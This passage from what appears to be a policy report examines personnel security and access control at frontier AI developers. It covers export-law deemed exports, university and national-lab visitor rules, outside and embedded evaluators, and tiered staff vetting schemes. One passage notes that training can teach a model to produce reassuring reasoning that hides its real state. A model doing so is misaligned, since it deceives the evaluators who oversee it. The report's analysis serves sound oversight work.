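After the incidents at Irregular, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out practices for outside evaluators. These include testing in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, checking the configuration before each test, defining what the model may do and monitoring it in real time. It is unclear how binding these practices are. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic will "require" testers to commit to them, but Diario TI's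 *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* reported that it had "asked" testers to adopt them.

| Requirement | What it asks for | How it bears on the Mythos case |
|---|---|---|
| NIST control PS-7 | Personnel rules for suppliers' workers, and notice when one leaves | Covers the worker's permission to use models |
| EU code of practice | Background checks on contractors who can reach weights, and a review of permissions every six months | Limited, because the group reportedly used the model without obtaining its weights |
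| Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy | Equivalent protection for models in partners' environments | Limited, for the same reason |
| Anthropic's August 2026 practices for testers | Isolation and monitoring of the model during tests | Little, because they mainly stop a model getting out, not an unapproved person getting in |

PS-7, the oldest and most general of these requirements, fits the case best. It applies to anyone with a login, whatever that person can open, while the rules written for AI developers are designed mainly to prevent either the theft of a file or the loss of control over a model. Even PS-7 would have done little if the worker was still under contract and in good standing. The "least privilege" control in the same catalogue would have helped more, because it limits each user to the access that their assigned tasks require.

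### Who is liable under US export law

Under the EAR, the party that releases the technology makes the deemed export, and that may be the developer or the supplier. Suppose a US evaluation firm employs the Indian contractor from the earlier example, who needed a licence to read the evaluation transcript. If the developer's engineer shows her the transcript, or she opens it through an account the developer gave her, the developer has made the release and is responsible for the missing licence.

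If the developer instead sends the transcript to the evaluation firm and the firm shows it to her, the firm makes the release, because sending a file to an American company inside the United States is not normally an export. The developer can still be liable if it helped to cause the violation, or if it went ahead knowing that the firm would show her the file without a licence. A developer that knows the firm's evaluators include Indian citizens, and deliberately avoids asking which of them will do the work, takes a considerable risk, given how BIS treats deliberate ignorance.

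A developer and its supplier can agree that the supplier will check nationality and pay for any mistake. This clause may let the developer recover money from the supplier, but it does not bind the government, which can impose a civil penalty without proving that the developer knew it was breaking the rules.

An employer that petitions for an H-1B visa, a common work visa for engineers, must certify whether it needs an export licence for the technology it will release to the worker. If a staffing agency is the petitioner, it signs the certification, even though it may not know what is in the developer's files.

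Export law probably did not apply to the Mythos access in April. The government had not yet imposed a licence requirement on any Mythos model, and typing questions into a model probably does not count as a release of its technology. The order of 12 June imposed a licence requirement, and its wording also covered suppliers' foreign workers. Two weeks later, an exemption was made for foreign employees of Anthropic and of listed partners, but it did not cover workers whose employers were not listed.

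### Few organisations, many workers

Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations, reasonably assuming that fewer users would mean less risk. But even a short list of organisations can include many people. By late May, the list had grown from about 40 organisations to roughly 200 in 15 countries, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

Anthropic has not published how many people at each organisation could use the model. If the average were 25, 1,000 people would have had access through the first 40 organisations and 5,000 through the 200, which is more than the staff of the invented developer described earlier. At the rate assumed there, one leaker per 1,000 people, the expected number of leakers would rise from one to five. Each organisation also has its own contractors, so these totals could be too low.

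The reported route went through a vendor that helped to evaluate Anthropic's models and, as far as anyone has established, not through any of those organisations. A list of approved customers would not necessarily include such a vendor. Cutting the list from 40 to 20 would not have changed that worker's permission. A developer that wants to know its exposure has to count accounts, including those of vendors and automated programs, and record what each one can do. Anthropic moved in this direction in August, when it said it was reducing the number of human and automated accounts that can reach model weights or customer data.

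Limiting the number of people with access still helps. Even 5,000 people are far fewer than the hundreds of millions who could use Fable 5 when Anthropic released it, and an unfamiliar account is easier to notice in a small group. People who could only question Mythos had no copy of the model to take away, so Anthropic could end their access once it identified them.

Halving the list of organisations would also have left some software unrepaired for longer. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities between April and late May, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Removing unneeded accounts at the organisations and at Anthropic's own vendors would not have delayed any repairs.

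## Visiting researchers and outside evaluators

Unlike contractors, who do a developer's work, visiting researchers usually bring their own projects and want to publish the results. Since the 1980s, the US government has generally left publishable research unrestricted, even when foreign visitors take part. This protection depends on the freedom to publish, so a visitor to a frontier AI company often falls outside it.

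### The Corson report

In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. In the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel reported a strong consensus that universities and open scientific communication had caused very little of the problem.

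The panel recommended leaving all university research open unless it involved a technology that met four criteria:

- It is developing fast, and little time passes between a basic discovery and its use.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage.
- Only the United States has the information, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

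A technology that failed any one of these criteria would stay unrestricted. A secret method for training AI models would probably meet the first, and also the second, because it is a production technique with military uses. Whether it would give a rival country a significant military advantage is arguable. The last criterion is the hardest to meet, because Chinese developers do advanced research of their own. But a method known to only one US company would meet it until someone else discovered the method.

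Some research might meet all four criteria without justifying classification. For these cases, the National Academies panel would let the government and a university agree in writing on limited restrictions. The government could bar citizens of designated countries from a particular project it funded, but not from entering the university's buildings or attending its classes. It could also ask to see a manuscript and request changes within 60 days, but the researchers could refuse to make them. The panel did not want universities to have to monitor their foreign visitors, or officials to use the EAR or ITAR in these cases.

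The panel therefore accepted a nationality test, but only for projects that had already met strict criteria based on their subject.

### Classification as the normal means of restriction

President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, in September 1985. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency has to classify the research.

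The agency must consider classification before it awards a grant, often before anyone knows who will visit the laboratory. If it decides against classification, it cannot impose a milder restriction, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Congress can therefore still restrict research by law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum gave the administration a loophole.

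In July 2026 the NSF announced a restriction that does not involve classification. Researchers cannot use its money to collaborate with organisations on certain US government lists, or with those organisations' employees. The NSF plans to apply the ban in the fiscal year that began on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026). *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the ban replaces case-by-case approval. The ban excludes collaborators because of their employer, even if their own work is harmless and everyone intends to publish it. This is hard to reconcile with NSDD-189 unless a statute authorises it.

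### Why the same visitor may need a licence at a company

The EAR contain a similar protection. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and have not accepted restrictions on the work for commercial or national security reasons. The exemption can apply even if no journal has accepted the paper.

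Suppose a Chinese researcher spends the spring at a US university, working on a way to detect when an AI model hides its abilities. She and her hosts intend to publish everything, so her hosts can share their results with her without a deemed export licence. In the summer she continues the work at an AI company, which decides to keep an improved version of the method secret. That version becomes subject to the EAR as soon as the company decides this.

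Even so, she needs a licence only if the method matches a Commerce Control List entry that applies to China, or if an end-use control applies. Often neither will, and she can carry on as before, but the company, unlike the university, has to check.

The exemption depends on the freedom to publish, whether the laboratory belongs to a company or a university. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory in California, warns its staff that a project loses the exemption if they accept limits on publication or on the citizenship of the research team. A university that agreed to exclude some nationalities from a project, as the Corson panel would have allowed, could therefore bring that project under the export rules, at least until the university had met the government's conditions and was free to publish.

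The exemption also covers only what the research produces. If a developer lends a university controlled source code, the university may need a licence to show it to a foreign visitor, even if the resulting paper will be public.

Companies often want to read a visitor's paper before it appears. BIS allows a research sponsor to do this only to check that the paper does not reveal secrets the sponsor supplied. It also allows a short delay to protect a patent. If the visitor accepts a general company veto over publication, the results are not exempt until the company lifts the veto.

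A developer can avoid most of these problems by giving visitors public material. When Anthropic launched a fellowship programme for AI safety research in 2024, it planned for the fellows to work mainly with open models and public interfaces, and to aim to publish a paper. Public material suits research on general methods, but evaluators cannot use it to check whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

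### The UK's approval scheme

The UK vets many foreign researchers before they start work. Its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) covers subjects that could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional weapons. Loughborough University's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* lists artificial intelligence, computer science and mathematics among these subjects, so a foreign academic may need approval even for harmless AI research.

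Citizens of the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and Japan are exempt from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). Everyone else who wants to study or research a listed subject must obtain a certificate before applying for a visa or starting work. The application is free. Since May 2021 the scheme has also covered researchers on visitor visas, according to the University of Nottingham's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*. The University of Cambridge's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) Guidance* (2021) says departments should keep people without the required certificate out of secure laboratories.

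Subject and nationality determine who needs a certificate. Officials then vet each applicant for the risk that knowledge will reach a foreign weapons programme, so a Chinese applicant can pass and an Indian applicant can fail. In a parliamentary answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government called the scheme "country-agnostic" and gave this as its reason for not publishing decisions by country. That description ignores the nationality exemptions. Without figures by nationality, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat applicants from the remaining nationalities alike.

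In 2025 ATAS officials approved 28,370 applications and refused 1,343, or about 4.5% of decisions. They refused 7.3% of researchers and 4.0% of students. ATAS refused one applicant for every 21 it approved, while the FBI found one restricted person for every 234 approvals under the US pathogen rules in 2024. Part of the difference may be that the FBI searches mainly for a fixed set of disqualifying facts, while ATAS officials judge risk. Nobody knows what the refused applicants would have done, so the higher rate does not prove that ATAS prevents more misuse.

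The delays also affect people who pass. In January 2026 the minister Seema Malhotra told Parliament that the government had received about 35,000 applications in the previous year and completed about 98% within its standard of 30 working days (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That would leave about 700 applicants waiting longer. Applications had risen by roughly 80% since 2017, when the Foreign and Commonwealth Office recorded 19,300.

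Wendy Chamberlain, the member of Parliament for the area that includes the University of St Andrews, described delays of up to six months, which affected the start dates of a tenth of the university's ATAS students. Her speech, in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2026), also included the case of a Syrian academic whose father died while he was renewing his visa. Officials told him he would have to restart both his visa and ATAS applications if he left the country, and he missed the funeral. His check finished within the 30-day standard, and he passed.

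The Russell Group, an association of UK universities, told Chamberlain that some researchers had gone to other countries instead, and that large businesses had left university-led projects because they could not wait. An AI developer that vetted visitors this way could lose some of them even if it approved almost everyone.

### Guest researchers at US government laboratories

The US Energy Department runs national laboratories whose work ranges from basic physics to nuclear weapons. Berkeley Lab must follow the department's Order 142.3C, which governs access by foreign employees, affiliates and visitors. In December 2025, Jefferson Lab (2025), a nuclear physics laboratory in Virginia, told its community that vetting would take longer for citizens of certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. At these laboratories, nationality affects how long the check takes but does not alone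 decide the result.

The rules are stricter at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which work on nuclear weapons. Starting in April 2025, Congress barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the labs' non-public areas (Ambrose, 2024, *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*). The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* requires a background review before the labs admit citizens of other countries on a list of sensitive nations. The defence bill for 2026 added restrictions on citizens of the same four countries at Energy Department facilities, with some exceptions, according to The Washington Times (2025).

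Some politicians want to extend the bar. According to MeriTalk, Paul Dabbar, a former senior official at the department, argued that its orders left too much to the discretion of laboratory staff and that Chinese law requires Chinese citizens to hand over information on request. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *GATE Act of 2025* (2026) would prohibit the national laboratories from admitting certain nationals of listed countries, including China and Russia. Discretion makes decisions less consistent, but it also lets a laboratory admit an astronomer whom nobody suspects and whose project has no military use.

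According to AIP, a US physics organisation, the department's laboratories gave access to around 40,000 people in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 Chinese and Russian citizens. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), senators complained that Chinese nationals had made about 1,900 short visits in fiscal 2025. These figures include only people whom the laboratories admitted, so they can't be used to calculate a refusal rate to compare with that of ATAS.

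The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, includes the government's centre for testing AI models. In early 2026, supervisors told NIST's foreign researchers that they could stay for no more than three years, including time already spent there. Reviews would begin in March with citizens of China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and end late in the year with those of close allies such as Canada and the UK. According to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026), NIST scientists understood that the limit applied even to green-card holders. If so, it would be broader than the deemed export rule.

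A three-year limit affects people according to how long their work takes, not how sensitive it is. Doctoral projects at NIST often take five years or more, so the limit threatened students most. One senior scientist said that managers had advised hiring an American, having a foreign colleague train that person, and then removing the foreigner.

The researchers heard all this by word of mouth. Their first written notice was a 6 March email from the acting director, Craig Burkhardt, denying any explicit ban or mandatory time limit. Sources told Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) that by then NIST had shortened some researchers' agreements and had not restored the original dates. Some foreign researchers were already leaving. The episode caused much of the harm that a nationality restriction would have, even though NIST may never have formally adopted one.

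| Scheme | Who it affects | What decides access | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK ATAS | Citizens of non-exempt countries in listed subjects | Vetting of each applicant | 28,370 approvals and 1,343 refusals in 2025 |
| US nuclear weapons laboratories | Citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Nationality, for non-public areas | No separate refusal figures |
| Other Energy Department laboratories | Foreign staff and visitors | Vetting, which takes longer for some countries | More than 8,000 Chinese and Russian citizens admitted to all the department's laboratories in fiscal 2023 |
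| NIST, as researchers described it in early 2026 | Non-citizens, reportedly including permanent residents | Time already spent at NIST and a review scheduled by country | Several hundred people potentially affected |

### What outside evaluators see

An outside evaluator is more like a visitor to a weapons laboratory than a university guest. To find out whether a model is dangerous, the evaluator may need to use it before release, without its safety filters, and to know how the company trained it.

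METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 is a useful example because METR published the terms. During three weeks of access before the release, METR's staff could read the model's full reasoning (the text it produces while working through a problem), which OpenAI does not show to ordinary users. OpenAI also answered a list of METR's questions about the model and its training. METR needed these answers because training can teach a model to produce reassuring reasoning, which would make the reasoning poor evidence of safety.

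METR's staff evaluated GPT-5 under a confidentiality agreement. They had to rely on OpenAI's answers about training, which they could not fully check. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report before publication. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025), METR disclosed the approval requirement, attributed it to the sensitive information OpenAI had shared, and noted that it had not applied to the other reports on METR's website.

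OpenAI had a good reason to check the report for trade secrets. But a communications department also protects a company's reputation, and readers could not tell whether OpenAI's had asked for changes or why. METR disclosed the condition, which at least let readers take it into account.

OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other evaluators allow more than this, including access to source code and training data. Either could help a rival or a thief, and most fellows would not need them.

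The UK's AI Security Institute is a publicly funded government body, so it does not depend on a developer's fees. But it still needs US companies to give it access, and most of its staff are probably foreign persons under US law. The June 2026 order cut it off from two Anthropic models while it was still evaluating them, although nobody had accused its staff of anything.

### The pledges to host embedded evaluators

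On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing the development of the most capable AI. He proposed, among other things, that developers embed evaluators from outside organisations within their companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

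An evaluator who is present throughout development has advantages over one who receives a nearly finished model. She can notice a worrying result months before release, when the company can still easily change its plans. She can also hear about a failed experiment and ask for a file that nobody thought to offer. But she may come to depend on the goodwill of the people she is checking, especially if she works beside them and hopes to stay.

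On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own procedures may not test its models, so the accord does not replace the two pledges.

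The accord is not legally enforceable, and the pledges are voluntary. Their value will depend on the contracts the companies sign with evaluators, particularly on what happens when a company wants to refuse a request.

### Who should be able to refuse an evaluator

Developers have good security reasons to refuse some visitors. An evaluator with access to unreleased models and training methods could leak them just as an employee could. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to recruit someone at a small testing organisation than at a company with its own counterintelligence staff.

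If a developer can refuse access to anyone it chooses, it can exclude the evaluators most likely to criticise it and call the decision a security measure. Even if it rarely does this, evaluators who need access to the next model have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one.

For ordinary scientific exchanges, the Corson panel wanted hosts to invite at least half of the visitors, based on the visitors' publications and competence. This makes sense when both sides want a productive collaboration, but the same rule for evaluators would let a company choose its own examiners. The testing organisation should choose its staff, and the developer should be able to object to a named person only by giving evidence of a security risk. Someone independent of both would have to judge that evidence, or the developer would still have a veto.

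This approach screens individuals for misuse risk and strictly limits how many evaluators have access. A nationality test would be a poor substitute because it could exclude a foreign government's entire institute while admitting an American nobody had vetted.

Vetting would have to happen well before a model was ready. The UK's standard of 30 working days is about six weeks, twice as long as METR had with GPT-5. If the developer started vetting only once it had a model to test, a slow check could prevent the evaluation.

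Evaluators often don't need copies of what they see. They can query a model on the developer's servers and read training records on its premises, which makes a large theft harder. The developer should not be able to use this arrangement to control what they read. If it withholds a document, it should have to tell the evaluators that the document exists and why it is withheld, so that they can report the gap. Anthropic has promised something close to this for outside reviewers of certain Risk Reports, whose copy can omit only what the law requires Anthropic to withhold.

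Publication needs a separate rule. Under the Corson panel's proposal, the government could request changes to a paper but not order them. That would be too weak for an evaluation transcript with working instructions for a biological weapon, because the developer should be able to block its publication. For the evaluators' conclusions, a right to request changes would be enough. Evaluators could then publish that a model had given dangerous help, and how confident they were, without revealing the help itself.

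Evaluators also need some protection if they find a danger that the company will not acknowledge. California's SB 53 does not cover visiting researchers, so an embedded evaluator who had signed a confidentiality agreement could take a greater legal risk by going to the authorities than an employee would.

Even if a developer gave up its power to refuse access, a foreign evaluator might need an export licence to see controlled technology. The developer would have to apply for the licence, and could obstruct the evaluation by applying slowly. A contract could set a deadline for the application, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security would still decide whether to grant the licence.

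## Vetting people according to the access they hold

A developer can combine the category and misuse tests by sorting its capability information according to the harm a leak would do, then vetting each person in proportion to their access. In July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel proposed a version of this for frontier AI companies as an alternative to barring foreign staff. The sorting is a category test by subject and role, while the vetting is mainly a misuse test because its result is meant to depend on the person's own contacts and conduct.

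### The technology control plan

The proposal builds on the technology control plan. Defence contractors, chip makers, aerospace companies and universities have used such plans for decades to employ foreign staff around export-controlled technology. According to Khawam and Schnabel, BIS looks for six elements in a plan:

- commitment from management;
- physical security;
- information security;
- personnel screening;
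- training;
- self-evaluation.

At an AI developer, management commitment could mean that one executive can refuse a research team access even if this delays a release. Physical security would have to cover meeting rooms as well as data centres. For self-evaluation, the company could regularly compare who can open each file with who should be able to.

Information security would include the logs of prompts and replies that Khawam and Schnabel recommend. The log of a biological-weapons evaluation contains every hazardous answer the testers obtained, so anyone who reviews it needs vetting at least as thorough as the testers'. The developer also has to protect the logs as carefully as the evaluation results, because someone who stole them could get all of those answers at once.

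A control plan does not replace an export licence, although BIS can grant one on condition that the employer follows its plan.

### How the checks increase with access

Khawam and Schnabel would apply only the lightest check to most staff. The developer would establish each person's immigration status and compare their name with government lists of restricted people and organisations. This is quick and cheap, but it finds only people a government has already listed, and someone with a common name may match an entry by accident.

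Staff who query unreleased models, or run cyber evaluations or evaluations related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, would also undergo a review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries. The term comes from section 126.18 of the ITAR, the arms-export rules. It covers regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion. Khawam and Schnabel cite the section because it does not treat nationality alone as a reason to refuse access. It is a limited precedent, however, because it was written for the staff of foreign organisations that already have US approval to receive defence items, and it presumes that an employee with substantive contacts in a prohibited country is a diversion risk.

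The strictest checks would apply to the few people who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards. For these people, the developer would adapt SEAD-4, the guidelines US officials use to decide on security clearances. The guidelines cover concerns including foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. Each person would complete a detailed questionnaire, and the developer would keep checking for changes after granting access.

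Federal agencies already set the depth of an investigation by a job's risk and sensitivity, which together measure how much damage someone in that job could do, according to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*.

The middle group may be much larger than the proposal implies. Khawam and Schnabel expect most employees to need only the lightest check. But if engineers write code with an unreleased model every day, most of the technical staff would need a review of their foreign contacts. The developer could keep the group small by giving most staff a version of the model with full safeguards and reviewing only those who use the model without them.

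The three groups also leave out people who know secret training methods but never access the weights. An engineer who designs a new method may need a deeper check than a tester who uses an unreleased model for an afternoon.

### What RAND's security levels require of staff

RAND's 2024 study of model weights recommends more demanding personnel measures as the expected attacker becomes more capable. At level 4, which is meant to withstand most state attackers, the developer would run an advanced insider-threat programme and occasionally test employees' integrity. It would also vet investors and other people with influence over the company, whom vetting based only on logins would miss. At level 5, everyone would be supervised in the most secure areas, regardless of their vetting results.

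The 32 experts RAND interviewed, two of whom specialised in insider threats, disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to model weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the company cut the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. As a compromise, RAND suggests building restricted interfaces, like the tools Anthropic planned for its researchers. A developer that did this would also have fewer people to put through the strictest checks.

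The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applies the same five levels to training methods and other technical ideas. Insider-threat programmes begin at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 add government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These restrictions affect more of the working day than controls on weights do, because staff remember ideas and discuss them with colleagues. A company may choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thinks an attacker is more likely to want the weights. The same engineer could then need a deep check to work with the weights and almost none to work on the methods.

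### The Security Level 5 standard

The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies, is turning RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements. It wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

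The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire for US security clearance applicants, and the employer checks the answers against sources a private company may lawfully use.

| Sensitivity level | Check | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ordinary company access | Questionnaire, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement and acceptance of monitoring |
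| 2 | Questionnaire, repeated periodically | Same as level 1 |
| 3 | Questionnaire, repeated periodically | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and their references | Give notice of travel; accept that critical operations need two people's approval |
| 5, people responsible for weights | Same as level 4, repeated every 13 months | Special rules for handling weights; restrictions after leaving the job |

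These checks would be a lot of work. If the hypothetical developer described earlier put all 3,000 of its staff through the questionnaire every 18 months, it would process 2,000 questionnaires a year, not counting those for new employees or the more frequent checks at higher levels.

The building rules could also require level 5 vetting for many more people than the job descriptions suggest. Only level 5 staff may enter a protected area without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Every terminal on the protected research network is inside such an area, so an ordinary researcher who uses the network all day would need either the highest level of vetting or a constant escort. In a later development copy of the standard, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* refers instead to people with unescorted access to the isolated systems that hold the weights. If that wording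 is kept, fewer people will need the deepest check.

Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether private vetting can be good enough. They also haven't settled how to screen people who are not US citizens, whose records may be in a country that will not share them. An engineer from Canada might easily prove ten years of jobs and addresses, while one from Iran might be unable to, for reasons unrelated to loyalty.

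Few companies are likely to be near this standard. In an undated talk, *Security*, a leader of the SL5 work guessed that most frontier developers were between levels 2 and 3. Companies do not publish enough for anyone to confirm this personal estimate.

### The government's offer to help with vetting

A private investigator without access to intelligence files may not recognise that an engineer's consulting client is a front company. RAND expected security level 5 to require help from the national security community. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, has since proposed a national programme to reach that level. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists personnel security among the needs the programme would address.

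On 5 June 2026, a week before the order against Anthropic, President Trump issued a memorandum that could give AI companies government help with vetting staff. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, testing companies' defences and "assisting with personnel vetting".

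The word "may" means an agency can set up a partnership without vetting anyone. The memorandum does not specify whose records officials would search, whether contractors and visitors could take part, who would make the final decision, or how a rejected person could appeal. It creates no right that a company or an employee could enforce in court.

The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop the partnerships. The memorandum does not require them to publish what they arrange, so a vetting programme could operate without the public knowing its criteria or how many people it refused.

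Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access. This would protect the government's sources, but the company could not judge the strength of the evidence and the employee could not respond to it. The FBI's checks for work with dangerous pathogens are fairer in this respect, because the law lists nine disqualifying categories and rejected applicants can ask for a review. Officials vetting AI staff could publish their criteria and offer a similar review without revealing the intelligence in any particular case.

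Developers might also hesitate to depend on the government to vet their staff. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and the government had already used an export order against one developer after a dispute with its management. An agency that could delay vetting a company's staff would have another way to pressure the company.

### Discrimination law

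The Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits most employers from rejecting or dismissing US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and, in most cases, permanent residents because of their citizenship status. The export rules do not count these groups as foreign persons, so an employer that applies those rules correctly has no reason to exclude anyone whom this part of the Act protects.

An engineer on a temporary work visa does not have this protection, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 still prohibits larger employers from discriminating against her by national origin in hiring, dismissal or working conditions. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that a rule based on citizenship does not automatically violate Title VII, but may do so if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. A developer that restricted files to US citizens would be less likely to violate Title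 VII than one that excluded people born in China, but it could violate the Immigration and Nationality Act if the restriction led it to turn away permanent residents.

In April 2023, General Motors agreed to pay a $365,000 civil penalty to settle claims by the Justice Department. The company had combined its export check with its check that every new employee may work in the United States, and had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport, which it did not need to comply with the export rules. An AI developer can avoid this mistake by keeping the two checks separate and asking everyone the same question about their status.

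Legal penalties give employers a reason to be too strict. *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026) puts the maximum civil fine under the EAR at about $374,000 or more per violation, slightly more than General Motors' entire penalty. Wilful violations can lead to 20 years in prison. A compliance officer who is unsure whether a file is controlled may therefore keep it from a foreign colleague, even if no licence is required.

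### California's rules on background reports

Many frontier developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background reports that employers buy from outside investigators. The employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get their written permission and let them ask for a copy of the report.

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group to counter economic espionage, wants Congress to override these requirements. Lyons (2026) argued in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* that they effectively prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. A candidate who reads a counterintelligence report could learn which of their contacts had attracted attention, and warn them. Lyons also pointed out that a company may be unable to find out that a new employee is also paid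 by a programme linked to the Chinese military.

The California law is less of an obstacle than Lyons suggests. It allows these investigations, and telling people that their job requires one reveals little when everyone in the same job has one. Employers also do not need to give notice or obtain permission when they order a report because they suspect the person of wrongdoing. A routine check that unexpectedly finds something is more difficult, because the employer has already told the person that they can have a copy of the report.

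Privacy law is useful here because investigators make mistakes. A report might confuse two engineers with the same name, or list a research grant as undisclosed when the engineer had declared it to a previous employer. If the engineer never sees the report, she cannot correct it, and her next employer may buy the same one. These errors would most harm people whose names investigators often mistranslate or confuse, including many Chinese researchers. Keeping reports secret also makes it easier for an employer to reject someone because of their nationality and blame the report.

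Khawam and Schnabel want a narrower override than Lyons does, limited to specified sensitive AI jobs and to the state procedural rules that cause the difficulty. Congress could narrow it further by letting an employer delay disclosure or remove a source's name while an independent reviewer examines the full report. The person being vetted would still learn the substance of the accusation and have a chance to answer it. There is a good case for this kind of exception, but a weak one for exempting every technology company's background checks.

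Even if this law were changed, others would still restrict monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues also list California's general privacy law and Illinois's law on fingerprints and other biometric data as unresolved problems. A company with offices in several states might have to adapt its checks to each state's laws.

In June, the privacy group EPIC said the presidential memorandum paid "lip service" to privacy and civil liberties (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). EPIC was criticizing the government's use of AI for national security, but a secret vetting scheme would raise similar objections.

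### What excluding foreign researchers would cost

The case for individual vetting depends partly on how much US developers would lose by excluding foreign staff. Khawam and Schnabel rely on the CSET and MacroPolo figures mentioned earlier, which cover different groups of people.

| Source of the figure | Date | Who counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | July 2023 | Leading AI researchers based in the United States who were born or educated abroad | About 70% |
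| MacroPolo | 2024 | Researchers published at NeurIPS and other leading AI conferences who took their first degree in China | 38%, up from 29% five years earlier |

Neither figure measures citizenship or immigration status, so neither gives the number of people whom a bar on foreign persons would affect.

Khawam and Schnabel also cite MacroPolo for the claim that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at US institutions. If this figure and the 38% figure describe the same group, researchers educated in China and working outside the United States would make up only about 11% of the authors at leading conferences. That looks too low, given how much research Chinese institutions publish. The 72% may describe a narrower group, such as those who went abroad for further study, so it should not be used to estimate how many people a bar would affect.

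The figures are good evidence that American AI depends heavily on people who grew up or studied outside the United States. They do not show how many of these people would leave if a developer denied them access to certain files, or how much the developer's work would slow down. A researcher who loses access to weapons evaluations but keeps her own project has less reason to leave than one who can no longer use the company's main model.

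China recruits AI researchers through programmes such as Qiming, and has approached leading scientists who have no connection with the country. If a bar on all foreign persons led researchers to leave, it could therefore help China recruit Canadians and Indians as well as its own citizens. Even Lyons, who wants much tougher action against Chinese espionage, told the Senate that America's ability to attract talent, including Chinese talent, was one of its most decisive advantages.

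### Pressure that begins after the check

People who favour a nationality bar can object that vetting cannot detect pressure that has not yet begun. Besides pressure on relatives, Lyons mentions exit bans, which stop a person from leaving China. He adds that researchers often do not know that the organisation inviting them to a conference or offering them a visiting post works for the state.

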